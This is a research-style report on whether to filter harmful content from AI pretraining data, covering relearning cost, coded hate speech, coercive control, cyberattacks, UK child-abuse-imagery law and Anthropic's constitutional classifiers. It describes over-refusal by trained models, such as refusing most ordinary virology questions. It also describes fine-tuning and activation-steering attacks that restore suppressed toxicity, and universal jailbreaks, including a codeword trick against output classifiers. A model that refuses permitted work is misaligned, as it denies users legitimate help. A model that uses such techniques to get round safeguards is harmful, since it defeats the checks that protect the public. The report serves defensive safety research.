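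In experiments by Roland and colleagues, switching a module off worked about as well as filtering the subject out. With four sensitive subjects, one training run replaced five. When only half of the data was labeled by subject, the modules worked better than filtering. The filtered models did as well on the unwanted subjects as an ordinary model 85 percent of the way through training, compared with 60 percent for the modular model. The researchers have not tested how well the modules work after a developer fine-tunes the model as an assistant.

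Another reply is that trained refusal hurts legitimate users too. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to refuse hazardous biology questions, and it then refused 97 of 166 ordinary questions about virology.

They got a better result by teaching the model more about the hazard, through a form of inoculation. First they continued its pretraining on biology papers, with a special marker before each hazardous sentence. Then they fine-tuned it on hazardous questions in two versions, one with the marker and the correct answer, the other with no marker and a refusal. The marker never appears in normal use, so the model refuses. This model refused only 33 of the 166 virology questions. It withheld hazardous answers less thoroughly than the model trained only to refuse, scoring 17.9 percent on the exam on biological threats, compared with 1.9 percent.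 The original model had scored 79.2 percent.

Lee and colleagues then varied the share of hazardous answers in the fine-tuning data that were correct, from 30 to 100 percent. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to be better at refusing only hazardous questions, though the correlation was moderate (0.54 across 24 runs). This supports the case for exposure on the subject where the case for ignorance is strongest, because having the dangerous answer seems to help a model distinguish the questions that do not lead to it. But the researchers designed the method only for companies that keep their weights private. The model still contains the hazardous answers, and the fine-tuning has trained it to produce them.

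## Relearning cost as the line between style and knowledge

Orgad and colleagues' pruned models answered harmful requests again after fine-tuning on only 30 examples. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had still not caught up with the unfiltered one after training on 305 million tokens of biology papers. Differences like this suggest that a model needs much less training to recover a style than to recover a body of facts. If that is generally true, filtering abuse out of the training data will hardly slow down someone who can change a model's weights, while filtering out weapons science might. Testing this requires a measure of relearning effort that applies to both styles and facts.

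### Defining the cost

Relearning cost is the least fine-tuning that brings a filtered model within a chosen margin of an otherwise identical unfiltered model on a given test. In tokens or training steps, it is the smallest n for which

score(filtered model after n) ≥ score(unfiltered model) − margin

On the harder biology questions, for example, O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 43 percent and one of the filtered models scored 34 percent. With a margin of one point, the relearning cost would be the amount of fine-tuning needed to raise the filtered model's score to 42 percent.

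*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) had already defined a model's resistance as the fewest training steps needed to push it past the level of harm its developer will accept. Glarou and Jaggi replaced that fixed level with the performance of an unfiltered model, so their measure shows how long an attacker needs to undo the filter.

The least fine-tuning needed to restore a model is hard to find in practice, because nobody can try every way of fine-tuning it. When an attack succeeds, the minimum is at most what that attack used. When it fails, a better attack might still succeed with less. Glarou and Jaggi therefore searched for the learning rate and schedule that restored each model with the fewest tokens.

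An attacker also has to pay for more than computing:

total cost = computing + data + expertise

For the biology models, data could well be the largest expense in relearning. WMDP reportedly cost more than $200,000, about 4,000 times the computing cost of one long fine-tuning run, though an attacker would need only part of the dataset. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that it is not well understood how much more a model learns when more effort goes into a dangerous dataset. Abusive text costs almost nothing because anyone can copy it from a forum.

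### From tendencies to propensities

The distinction between style and knowledge goes back at least to Casper's 2023 post, *Deep Forgetting and Unlearning for Safely Scoped LLMs*, which distinguished tendencies from facts. Casper hoped to remove both from LLMs. *Deep Ignorance*, a paper he coauthored two years later, expressed doubt that filtering could remove tendencies, which it called propensities.

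O'Brien and colleagues were trying to reconcile their own success in biology with the results of Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues, which favored exposure. They give toxicity, attempted compliance with harmful requests, and acting on a particular set of principles as examples of propensities. A model can show any of these without precise knowledge. Scientific and engineering facts, by contrast, are precise, and a model learns them from a small subset of its training documents.

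Some dangerous knowledge doesn't fit the second half of that description. For example, aog worried that a model might piece together dangerous abilities from ordinary textbooks. No small subset of the training data teaches those abilities, so a filter has nothing obvious to remove. Another commenter on Casper's post replied that filtering could still help, because a model without the explicit instructions might have to work them out in writing, where a monitor could catch it.

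The propensity hypothesis also combines two claims, that a model needs exposure to harmful behavior to resist it and that filtering out examples of the behavior gives no lasting protection. The second could be true without the first. For example, toxic speech might be very easy to relearn even if a model could recognize it perfectly well without ever having read any. How easily a model relearns a behavior is evidence only about the second claim.

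Tice and colleagues' experiments with text about AI give the second claim some indirect support. When they added documents about well-behaved AI, filtering out discussion of AI gave only a small further benefit, which disappeared when they added those documents in a final round of training after the main stages. They concluded that the benefit did not justify the complexity of filtering or the risk of losing useful data. However, they did not measure how much training would bring the bad behavior back.

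### Attacking two small assistants

O'Brien and colleagues tested their hypothesis on two of Maini and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter models. Both were fine-tuned as assistants, but one was pretrained on an unfiltered corpus and the other on a corpus without toxic and harmful text.

The main attack fine-tuned each model on 3,900 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Training made five passes through the examples in batches of 16, which took 1,218 steps. The researchers also tried putting sample requests and harmful answers in the prompt, searching for text that would trigger compliance, and disturbing the models' internal activity directly. They then gave the models 250 new harmful requests, and GPT-4o graded whether the model tried to comply and how well it succeeded.

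On average, the filtered models resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered ones, and they were substantially more vulnerable to prompts containing examples. Both kinds of model held up fairly well against the other two attacks. O'Brien and colleagues see this as evidence that filtering may be fundamentally limited against behavior that conveys no precise information, though they warn against assuming large models would respond the same way.

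The test measured whether the model complied with harmful requests, not whether its language was toxic. A polite, well-organized guide to forging a prescription would count as a successful attack. The test did not cover slurs in reply to harmless questions, because every request in it was harmful.

More fundamentally, the result is a poor measure of relearning cost because filtering never removed the habit of complying. Both models learned to answer requests when they became assistants, so the attacker only had to extend that habit to requests they had learned to refuse. The experiment therefore shows that this filter did little to protect a trained refusal, but it is much weaker evidence about how hard it is to restore a style that a filter has removed.

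The grading also mixed style with knowledge. A model that agreed to explain a chemical synthesis but got it wrong would lose marks for the mistake, and a model this small makes many mistakes.

Circuit breaking was effective on these two assistants, although it had failed early when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their biology models. Because it protected refusals where filtering could not, the weakness may lie partly in the filter and not only in propensities as such. Training the models on harmful answers that Claude had rewritten to comply incompetently, however, gave little protection.

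### Teaching a model to be toxic

A direct test would be to pretrain a model without abusive text, fine-tune it on abusive text, and count the tokens it needs to become as toxic as an otherwise identical model pretrained on unfiltered data. No published study seems to have done exactly this, but several come close.

Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 with four passes through 351 examples of highly toxic text. Before the attack, the model's continuations of toxic prompts had an average toxicity score of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Afterward they scored 0.40 with the lowest of three learning rates and more than 0.70 with the other two. The attack needed very little training, but Meta had deliberately left toxic text in Llama 2's pretraining corpus, so it mostly removed the model's polite style rather than teaching it what abuse looks like.

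In a control closer to real ignorance, Rosati and colleagues took a model with random weights, which had never been trained, and fine-tuned it on harmful questions and answers. With 1,000 examples, it scored between 0.46 and 0.49 for harmfulness. With 10,000, it scored between 0.82 and 0.86, higher than the pretrained Llama 2 after the same attack, though it can't have been giving useful instructions. Rosati and colleagues judged the control unhelpful because the model was only mimicking the harmful text, but a style-like behavior is close to mimicry. The result suggests that a model can learn the surface of harmful text with little training, even from random weights. It also shows that an automatic score can be a very poor measure of whether a dangerous ability has returned.

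*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) has almost the right design for a direct test. It starts with a version of OLMo whose pretraining data had been rigorously filtered for toxicity. The researchers continued training it on the last four billion tokens of the original data, with toxic Reddit posts replacing some documents. They used ordinary training on this mixture as an upper bound on how unsafe the model could become, and compared it with a method for learning about toxicity without learning to write it. The same setup could measure relearning cost if researchers checked the model's toxicity at intervals and compared it with that of an OLMo trained on unfiltered text.

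Low initial toxicity does not seem to give a model much protection against fine-tuning that corrupts its behavior. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) compared Gemma, Llama 3 and Mistral models before and after such fine-tuning. Gemma was the least toxic before and the most toxic afterward. These models differ in many ways besides their training data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

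A filter may also leave much of a model's toxicity in place, so an attacker has less to restore. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained models on a billion tokens of web text, with and without the documents that a toxicity classifier flagged. They scored the results with the same classifier, which should make the filter look more effective. In a 1-billion-parameter model, filtering lowered the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts from 59 to 36 percent. By comparison, Rathi and Radford's medical filters had reduced their models' exam scores to about the level of random guessing.

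Coalson and colleagues got much further by training against toxicity. They estimated how much each token in the corpus contributed to toxic output and selected the worst 2 percent. The model then minimized

loss = −Σ log p(ordinary tokens) + Σ log p(selected tokens)

where p is the probability the model gives each token. The first sum rewards the model for predicting ordinary text, and the second penalizes it for predicting the selected tokens. The chance of a toxic continuation fell to 6.5 percent, though the model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

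But the suppressed toxicity was easy to restore. Coalson and colleagues found the direction in the model's last layer that separated toxic prompts from harmless ones. When they pushed the model's activity backward along it, the chance of a toxic continuation rose to 100 percent. Shifting an ordinary model along its own toxicity direction had a much smaller effect. The suppressed model had evidently learned which words to avoid, and someone with access to its weights could reverse that without fine-tuning. The result doesn't show that the text was still coherent, since the classifier would also label a string of swear words toxic.

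### Ten bits and twenty thousand

An illustration with invented numbers shows why a style might cost less to relearn than a body of facts. Suppose a model can already write in 1,024 styles, from legal English to playground insults, and fine-tuning only has to tell it which one to use. Information theory measures such a choice in bits, where one bit settles one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Each answer halves the number of styles left, so choosing one takes

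log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits

Now suppose a filter has removed 10,000 independent facts, each with four equally likely possibilities. Learning them takes

10,000 × log₂ 4 = 20,000 bits

A model could learn an insulting style from a few insults, and more insults would teach it nothing new. But learning one of the 10,000 facts would not help it infer the other 9,999. The test for leftover knowledge in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* relies on the same reasoning.

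The illustration assumes that the model already has the style and only needs to select it. A model that had read no abuse would have to learn the vocabulary, including coded insults that look innocent, and these are facts of a sort. Real scientific facts are also rarely independent, so a model that understands viruses in general needs less information to learn about a particular one. Finally, bits measure information rather than the amount of training needed, and a model may have to read a fact many times before it remembers it.

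*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* suggests that a model's knowledge of different virus families is partly separate. A 650-million-parameter model whose pretraining data excluded only some families lost little of its ability to predict proteins from the others. When the fine-tuning data left out retroviruses, the family on which the unfiltered models did best, restoring the rest of the lost ability took about as much fine-tuning as when they were included.

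But some of the lost ability came back without any viral data. The researchers fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of nonviral proteins, which the filter would have allowed. Its agreement with measurements of mutations in viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63 percent of its original gap with the unfiltered model. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so a gap remained between them. An attacker would care more about the 63 percent figure, since the filtered model is no less useful to him when the unfiltered one also improves.

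### Raising the price of knowledge

Glarou and Jaggi's suppression steps show that relearning cost can change a great deal while the filtered subject stays the same. All the models in this table were trained without the same medical documents, except those with token filtering, which removed individual medical words and phrases. RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activity, was applied after filtering. The table measures relearning cost as the millions of tokens of medical papers each model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

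| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Only suppression became much harder to undo as the models grew, even though Glarou and Jaggi used a gentler form of it in the largest model to protect general performance.

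How ignorant a model looks before an attack is a poor guide to how much training it needs to relearn what was removed. Before fine-tuning, the largest RMU model did slightly worse on medical questions than the suppressed model, but it needed only about a fourteenth as much training to catch up. Glarou and Jaggi saw something similar when they had the suppression steps and the ordinary steps share the optimizer's running record of earlier training. The models seemed far more ignorant of medicine, but nearly all of the extra ignorance disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

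The amount of relearning needed also depends on the test. At the end of the longest attacks, the suppressed models could predict the text of medical papers as well as the unfiltered models could, but they still did worse on medical questions than models with document filtering alone. An attacker who wanted correct answers would therefore have to do more work than the table suggests.

Even the highest figure in the table is only 0.01 percent of the model's pretraining tokens. Stronger suppression increased resistance to relearning up to a point, beyond which it did more damage to general ability and added little resistance.

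Larger protein models needed more data to recover from filtering, although the researchers had expected them to need less because they learn more from each step. They did learn faster, but filtering had also left them further behind. Restoring the ability to predict viral proteins took at most 0.44 exaFLOPs of computing (an exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations) for the model with 150 million parameters, 4.1 to 4.6 for the one with 650 million, and 14 to 24 for the one with 3 billion. These are ranges because the researchers tested the models only at intervals.

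Those figures are for the group of proteins on which performance recovered most slowly, which came from viruses that infect bacteria and viruses without a clear classification. In the 650-million-parameter model, performance on proteins from especially worrying pathogens recovered with about a third as much computing, and performance on influenza A had recovered by the first check. An average over a broad subject can therefore overstate the computing needed by an attacker who wants only one dangerous part of it.

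### A boundary or a scale

Relearning cost is a scale with no obvious point at which style ends and knowledge begins. Where a behavior falls on it depends on both the behavior and how the developer trained the model. The method in *Representation Noising* trains a model until its internal activity on harmful text resembles random noise. After that training, the attack that had made Llama 2 toxic left its toxicity score at 0.07 or lower, so a style can be hard to restore, at least with a small attack. Sam and colleagues likewise found that how well safe behavior survived fine-tuning on math depended on when in pretraining the safety lessons began.

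The existing results also don't show that relearning knowledge always takes more compute than relearning style. Undoing Glarou and Jaggi's medical filter took far less compute than undoing O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter, although both filters removed scientific knowledge. The studies used different models, subjects and tests. A proper comparison would need three models that differ only in their pretraining data: one trained without abusive text, one without virology and one on everything. The first two would then undergo the same range of fine-tuning attacks.

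For now, the price of data separates style from knowledge better than the price of computing does. Where researchers have restored a filtered ability, the computing has cost less than $100. Abusive text is free, while accurate instructions for making a weapon are scarce, and a person may need expertise to tell good ones from bad. With an open-weight model, though, only one attacker has to pay for retraining, because everyone else can download the retrained model once he uploads it.

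Knowledge can also be easy for a model to relearn when its source is public. A virus's protein sequences are precise facts, but most of the relevant ones are publicly available. For an attacker, retraining a model on them is closer in difficulty to retraining it on the forum's insults than on an unpublished method for making the virus spread.

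## Manipulation, abuse and other cases near the line

Insults are cheap for a model to relearn, and unpublished laboratory methods are expensive. Some harms are harder to place, because committing them and recognizing them take different kinds of knowledge. Relearning cost, the least fine-tuning that restores what a filter removed, measures only how hard it is to get the harmful ability back. A developer deciding what to filter also has to think about recognition, and about the people the model is supposed to protect. Three questions help:

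1. How much precise information does the harm need?
2. How much does recognizing it need?
3. What would the model's ignorance cost the people being protected?

Filtering looks most attractive when causing a harm takes a lot of precise information, recognizing it takes little, and the model's ignorance doesn't hurt potential victims. None of the four cases below fully meets these conditions.

### Coded hate speech

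Suppose people on a town's web forum start calling Roma families "the swallows" because some of them return every spring. One user writes, "The swallows are back. Somebody should knock down the nests."

Anyone who knows the nickname can write a post like this, and so can a model whose user explains the nickname in the prompt, so filtering abuse out of the training corpus would do almost nothing to prevent such posts. But a moderator needs to know what the nickname means to recognize the post as a threat, and a general understanding of hatred doesn't include that fact. The surrounding posts might make a perceptive model suspicious, but they might also look harmless.

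A toxicity filter could easily get this case backward. The threat contains no offensive word, so it would probably stay in the corpus, while an anti-racism group's page that explains the nickname and quotes the slurs it replaced might be removed. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence of the first error. The researchers collected more than 300 dogwhistles, expressions that sound innocent to most people but carry a second, often hateful, meaning for insiders, and found that harmful text using them tended to escape automated toxicity detection.

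They also tested whether GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, could identify dogwhistles and explain what they meant. Its performance varied widely with the type of expression and the group it targeted. Today's models can presumably recognize many more of these codes, but an average score could still hide failures on unfamiliar codes used against a particular group.

Filtering may make such gaps worse, since the strictest filter that Longpre and colleagues ran on C4 mostly weakened models' recognition of disguised abuse.

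Codes also change. If the forum invented its nickname last month, no existing model learned it in pretraining, whatever the developer left in the corpus. A moderator can solve this by listing current terms in the prompt. British rules on child abuse already allow something similar. In *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, Martin (2026) reports that the regulator Ofcom will let platforms judge an encrypted group chat partly by coded terms backed by a police report, so the platform only has to look for words whose meaning the police have supplied.

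This is a good reason to keep pages that explain hateful codes in training data. The case for keeping the hateful posts themselves is weaker, though they may help a model distinguish hateful uses of a term from innocent ones, such as a birdwatcher writing about nests.

### Manipulation, grooming and coercive control

Coercive control is a pattern of behavior by which someone isolates, monitors and dominates a partner or relative. Suppose a man sends his girlfriend these messages over three months:

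- "You always seem so upset after you've seen your sister."
- "Let me deal with the bank. You hate all that."
- "I worry when you don't answer. Could you leave your location on?"

A kind boyfriend might send any of these messages. They look very different if, by the end, his girlfriend no longer sees her sister, has to ask him for money and gets a call whenever she takes an unusual route home.

He already has the specific information this requires, which is about her. To help him, a model would only need to add tact, which it could have learned from love letters, advertisements, sermons and most novels. A model trained without all of those texts would not be a useful assistant.

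General-purpose models are already very good at persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) from AISI and Oxford report that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Persuasion is different from manipulation, and a model that gives someone good reasons to donate has done nothing wrong. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to manipulation in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation. That is reassuring about chatbots and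 economic policy, but less so about abusive relationships, because a boyfriend who controls the bank account has much more power over his partner than a chatbot has over its user.

Manipulation has proved harder to detect than insults. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) built a dataset called *MentalManip* from 4,000 fictional dialogues, labeled for manipulation, the techniques used and the weaknesses exploited. The leading models of the time identified and classified the manipulation poorly. Fine-tuning on existing datasets about toxicity and mental health did not solve the problem.

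This failure is a problem for the exposure argument. If reading abuse taught a model to recognize harm in general, the toxicity data should have helped. Apparently a model can read many insults without learning much about manipulation by someone who stays calm. However, the dialogues came from films, where manipulators may be more obvious than in real life, and newer models may do much better.

Thorn, a nonprofit that develops technology to protect children, defines grooming in *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) as building a trusted relationship with a child to prepare them for abuse and make them less likely to seek help. In *Helpful or Harmful?* (2024), Prosser and Edwards tested whether chatbots could identify grooming and give good advice about avoiding it. After more than 6,000 interactions, they concluded that no model was clearly suitable. The models behaved inconsistently,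 changes in the wording of a prompt could make a large difference, and some answers were potentially harmful, especially from open models.

Even a much better detector would struggle on a large platform, because grooming is rare compared with ordinary conversation. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves grooming, and a detector catches 90 percent of these while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the others. In a million conversations, it would produce

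correct alarms: 100 × 0.90 = 90

false alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct. The numbers are invented, but when most alarms are false, a platform needs a model that can explain its suspicions to a human reviewer as well as raise them.

A model's ignorance of abuse mainly harms victims. If a woman pastes in three months of messages with her boyfriend and asks whether she is overreacting, a model without knowledge of coercive control may tell her that he sounds caring, which is worse than refusing to answer. To recognize the pattern, the model needs training text about it, such as survivors' accounts, charities' advice and court judgments. Toxicity filters may remove some of the survivors' accounts.

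The same explanations could help an abuser. Thorn's list of ways offenders misuse AI includes getting advice on coercive control and on keeping victims from telling anyone. But intent is what separates the worried parent from the groomer, so a developer has to handle the difference mostly through trained refusal.

### Cyberattack skill

A programming mistake on a public library's website lets any visitor use the search box to read borrowers' home addresses. To fix the mistake, a programmer has to understand how a visitor could exploit it. For a flaw like this, the defender needs almost the same knowledge as the attacker.

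Thomas Kwa pointed out on LessWrong that programming ability is neither a fact nor a tendency. Breaking into a particular system also takes facts, such as which software it runs and which flaws that version has. But many of these facts are public so that administrators can repair their systems, and they go out of date quickly. Filtering the pretraining data would mostly remove old facts, and a model with web access could look up the new ones.

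The exam on biological threats introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) also has a section on computer security. The researchers used RMU to remove the hazardous knowledge this section tests from a model, which kept its general knowledge of computer science but lost even introductory knowledge of computer security. This suggests that RMU can remove knowledge of attacks while preserving general computing knowledge, but that it also removes knowledge needed for defense.

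Roland and colleagues' filtering did not affect other subjects, but their test of text prediction is weak evidence of how well a model can carry out attacks, because a model may be bad at predicting security reports and still be able to find a mistake in a program.

A model can also make up for missing knowledge more easily in software than in biology. If it can run programs, it can try an idea on a copy of the library's website, read the error message and try again. It might rediscover a type of flaw that its developer had removed from the training data. Rediscovering a fact about a biological virus requires a laboratory. Filtering is therefore a poor defense against copycat attacks on common software, but there is a better case for filtering details of, say, a power station's control systems, which few people can copy and practice on.

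Ignorance would harm the people who use software, because a model that has never learned about the library's mistake is likely to repeat it when a programmer asks for a search box. Anthropic's tests of Claude Haiku 5.5 showed that trained refusal has gaps here too. For the most dangerous skills, giving access only to vetted users seems more promising than keeping every copy of the model ignorant.

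### Child sexual abuse imagery

Developers have far less choice about exposing models to sexual images of children. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* explains that creating or possessing such material is illegal in the United Kingdom in all contexts, including when it is AI-generated. A company therefore cannot leave some in the corpus so that its model will recognize it.

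Removing the illegal images is not enough, because image models can combine things they learned separately. Thorn warns that a model trained on adult sexual content and on innocent pictures of children may combine the two. It advises developers of open models to try to keep images, video and recordings of children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual content. For tools that make people look younger, it advises developers to leave out the adult content instead.

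Partnership on AI (2024), a nonprofit coalition, published a case study by Thorn that describes one image model as unusually risky, partly because its training data mixed explicit images of adults with harmless images of children. The data also contained some abuse images, so the case cannot show how much the mixture contributed, and testing this directly would be a crime. Thorn rates the likely effect of separating the explicit adult images from the images of children as "significant" and cites research on how models combine harmless concepts.

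According to the UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, offenders train ordinary image models further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child. Thorn expects separated training data to make this harder but not prevent it. Nobody can lawfully measure how hard it is for a model to relearn to make abuse images, since that would mean restoring the ability and testing it.

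### Detection without open access

Much of the detection works by matching files, which requires no understanding of the images. A program can reduce a file to a hash, a short code computed from its contents, and compare that hash with those of images that investigators have already identified. A developer can check a training dataset this way without any employee looking at the originals.

British border officers can run a similar check on a traveler's phone. According to the factsheet, the scan takes about 15 seconds and uses a police database of millions of known files. The officer sees an alert but not the image. The scan misses anything that isn't in the database, including new images, which AI can make in large numbers.

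Detecting new images of child abuse requires a safety classifier, and someone with lawful access has to provide its training examples. A classifier trained on legal pornography instead may not be good enough. Thorn's *Safety by Design*, a review of companies' first year of progress, warns that generic adult-content filters may miss signs specific to child abuse material. AISI describes reliable detection in training data and model outputs as an unresolved technical problem. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, from Thorn and Carnegie Mellon University, list 15 open problems in the field and argue that AI safety research often relies on assumptions that the legal limits rule out.

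The law is nevertheless starting to require this kind of detection. On November 16, 2026, Ofcom completed rules that would require large platforms to look for previously unseen abuse material in content users share publicly. Martin reports that the rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

This division of labor is a problem for the strict version of the case for exposure. Some system has to learn from the harmful images, but it can be a closely guarded classifier that generates nothing. The assistant that people talk to can learn why it should refuse requests for such images from laws, news reports and survivors' accounts. As long as the classifier exists, children lose very little protection if the assistant never learns from the images.

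### Authorized testing in the United Kingdom

The same laws have made it hard to find out whether safeguards work. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they tested whether an AI could produce the material. Thorn suggests an indirect test that checks separately whether a model can produce adult sexual content and whether it can produce realistic pictures of children. A model that does both readily and is good at combining concepts is probably dangerous. The test would not detect a model's failure to combine the two, or a safeguard that works only on the combination.

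Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* addresses the problem by letting the government create a legal defense for people it authorizes to test whether a technology can produce prohibited material. The government can charge fees, attach conditions to an authorization, make breaking them a crime punishable by a fine, and withdraw the authorization. *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, a government announcement from November 2025, names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers.

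The defense would cover extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent, as well as images of children. It would also cover some text, including manuals on abusing children. Hanson explains in the letter that the government widened the plan to include advice on grooming techniques, so the defense matters for chatbots as well as image generators.

Ministers gained the power to create this defense on June 29, 2026, but it will not exist until they make detailed regulations. According to the official record, Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), a minister told the House of Lords that Parliament would have to approve those regulations. The government does not appear to have made any by early December 2026, so developers probably still have to rely on indirect tests. A new offense of making or possessing an image generator adapted for child abuse was also not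 yet in force in August.

When the defense takes effect, it will apply to testing. The Act doesn't mention training, so an authorized company apparently still couldn't add the images to a training corpus. The Act also doesn't require anyone to test. In a Lords debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill*, one speaker complained that the measure was "permission, not obligation" and supported an amendment that would have required companies to carry out risk assessments and, within 14 days, reduce any risk they found.

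| Case | Precise information the harm needs | What recognizing it needs | Cost of ignorance to the people being protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded hate speech | Very little beyond the code word | The current meaning of the code, from training or a list | High: threats stay online |
| Manipulation, grooming and coercive control | Little, apart from personal details the abuser often has | Knowledge of the pattern, and enough context to see it | High: a victim may get false reassurance |
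| Cyberattacks | Programming skill, plus facts about the target that are often public | Much the same knowledge as the attack | High: flaws go unnoticed, and the model may add new ones |
| Child sexual abuse imagery | Few facts, but an ability to produce or combine images | Hashes for known images, and a specialized classifier for new ones | Low for an assistant or image generator, but high if no classifier can find new images |

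## Using harm-fluent models to build safety classifiers and red-team data

A specialized classifier can learn to detect abuse images so that no assistant has to. Developers could divide the work similarly for text. An internal model that can write threats, scams and weapons instructions would produce training data for the safeguards around the public model. Someone who wants assistants to remain ignorant of harmful content could then accept that some system needs this knowledge and still keep it out of the public model.

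The inside model is harm-fluent: its developer keeps it able to produce harmful text to train or test safeguards. It is usually a "helpful-only" model, an assistant fine-tuned to do what people ask but not to refuse. So far, companies have mostly used such models to protect assistants that also have extensive knowledge of harm. The published results therefore show how well the protection works, but not whether the protected assistant needs that knowledge.

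### How Anthropic builds a constitutional classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the best-documented example, a pair of safety classifiers that Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers were most worried about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question about a subject. Making a weapon takes many steps, so a jailbreak that gets an answer about only one of them is of little use.

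The work starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. The rules for chemical weapons, for example, forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals but allow explanations of high-school chemistry. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post about the work, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Without the list of permitted topics, the classifiers refuse too many harmless requests.

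Next, a helpful-only model writes requests that cover all the categories, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. An ordinary assistant would refuse to write many of the examples that the classifiers most need.

The researchers then multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also describe known jailbreaks to a helpful-only model and ask it to invent new ones. To reduce false alarms, they add harmless requests collected from contractors.

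They use all this to fine-tune two versions of Claude as classifiers. One checks the user's request. The other checks the answer while Claude is still writing it, because users see the words as they appear. After each token, it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. By the later part of training, the estimate that counts is the highest so far:

estimate after token t = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₜ)

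Here s is the classifier's score at each token. The maximum matches how the classifier works in use, where a single score above the threshold stops the answer and later low scores cannot restart it. The developer chooses the threshold, and a lower one blocks more attacks but also more harmless conversations.

### Blocked attacks, refusals and cost

The first version was very hard to break and almost unusable. Later versions were much more practical:

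| System | Attacks | Refusals in ordinary use | Added computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours of attempts | About 44% of traffic | High |
| Improved version, 2025 | Blocked over 95% of automated jailbreaks, compared with 14% without classifiers | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 23.7% |
| Successor, 2026 | One serious weakness in 198,000 attempts | 0.05% of traffic | About 1% |

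For the prototype, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to people who could get Claude to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, and they submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions that were at least half as detailed as a helpful-only model's answers.

The 14 percent in the second row is the result for Claude's trained refusals alone. The attacks included known techniques and new ones, and the researchers kept only those that worked on a helpful-only model. Human attackers did better when Anthropic let the public attack a version of the system for a week in February 2025. Four participants got past all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

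Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trace some of the remaining weakness to checking the request and the answer separately. Suppose a user tells Claude to refer to every dangerous chemical as a food flavoring. The answer then reads like a recipe, and a classifier that receives only the answer has nothing to flag. They built a classifier that judges each answer together with the request. This raised the safeguard's compute use by half, so they added a probe that runs first and uses little compute.

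The probe uses Claude's own internal activity, which the system has to compute anyway. It screens every conversation and sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to the classifier. For those conversations, the final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Training the probe raised a problem of timing. Suppose a conversation begins with soap making and ends with nerve agents. Its training label is "harmful", but the part about soap is innocent, and a probe that learned to flag soap would be a nuisance. The researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time and gave each position in the conversation a weight:

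weight at t = exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(zₛ)

Here zₜ is the averaged score at position t, and the sum covers every position. Positions where the probe gives a low score get almost no weight, so it can score the soap as harmless without penalty. In a conversation labeled harmless, the same formula gives a confident false alarm a large weight, which trains the probe to avoid such errors.

The 2026 results are impressive, but some of the comparisons overstate them. At the older system's rate, testers would have found three or four serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could be partly luck. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87 percent drop in refusals, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent. But in Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, a system of the older type refused only 0.073 percent of traffic. They also report that experts outside the reward program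 found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

A refusal rate of 0.05 percent is one request in 2,000, and some of those refusals were presumably correct. The mistakes are not evenly spread, so a chemistry teacher will probably meet more refusals than someone planning a holiday. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more noticeably for chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

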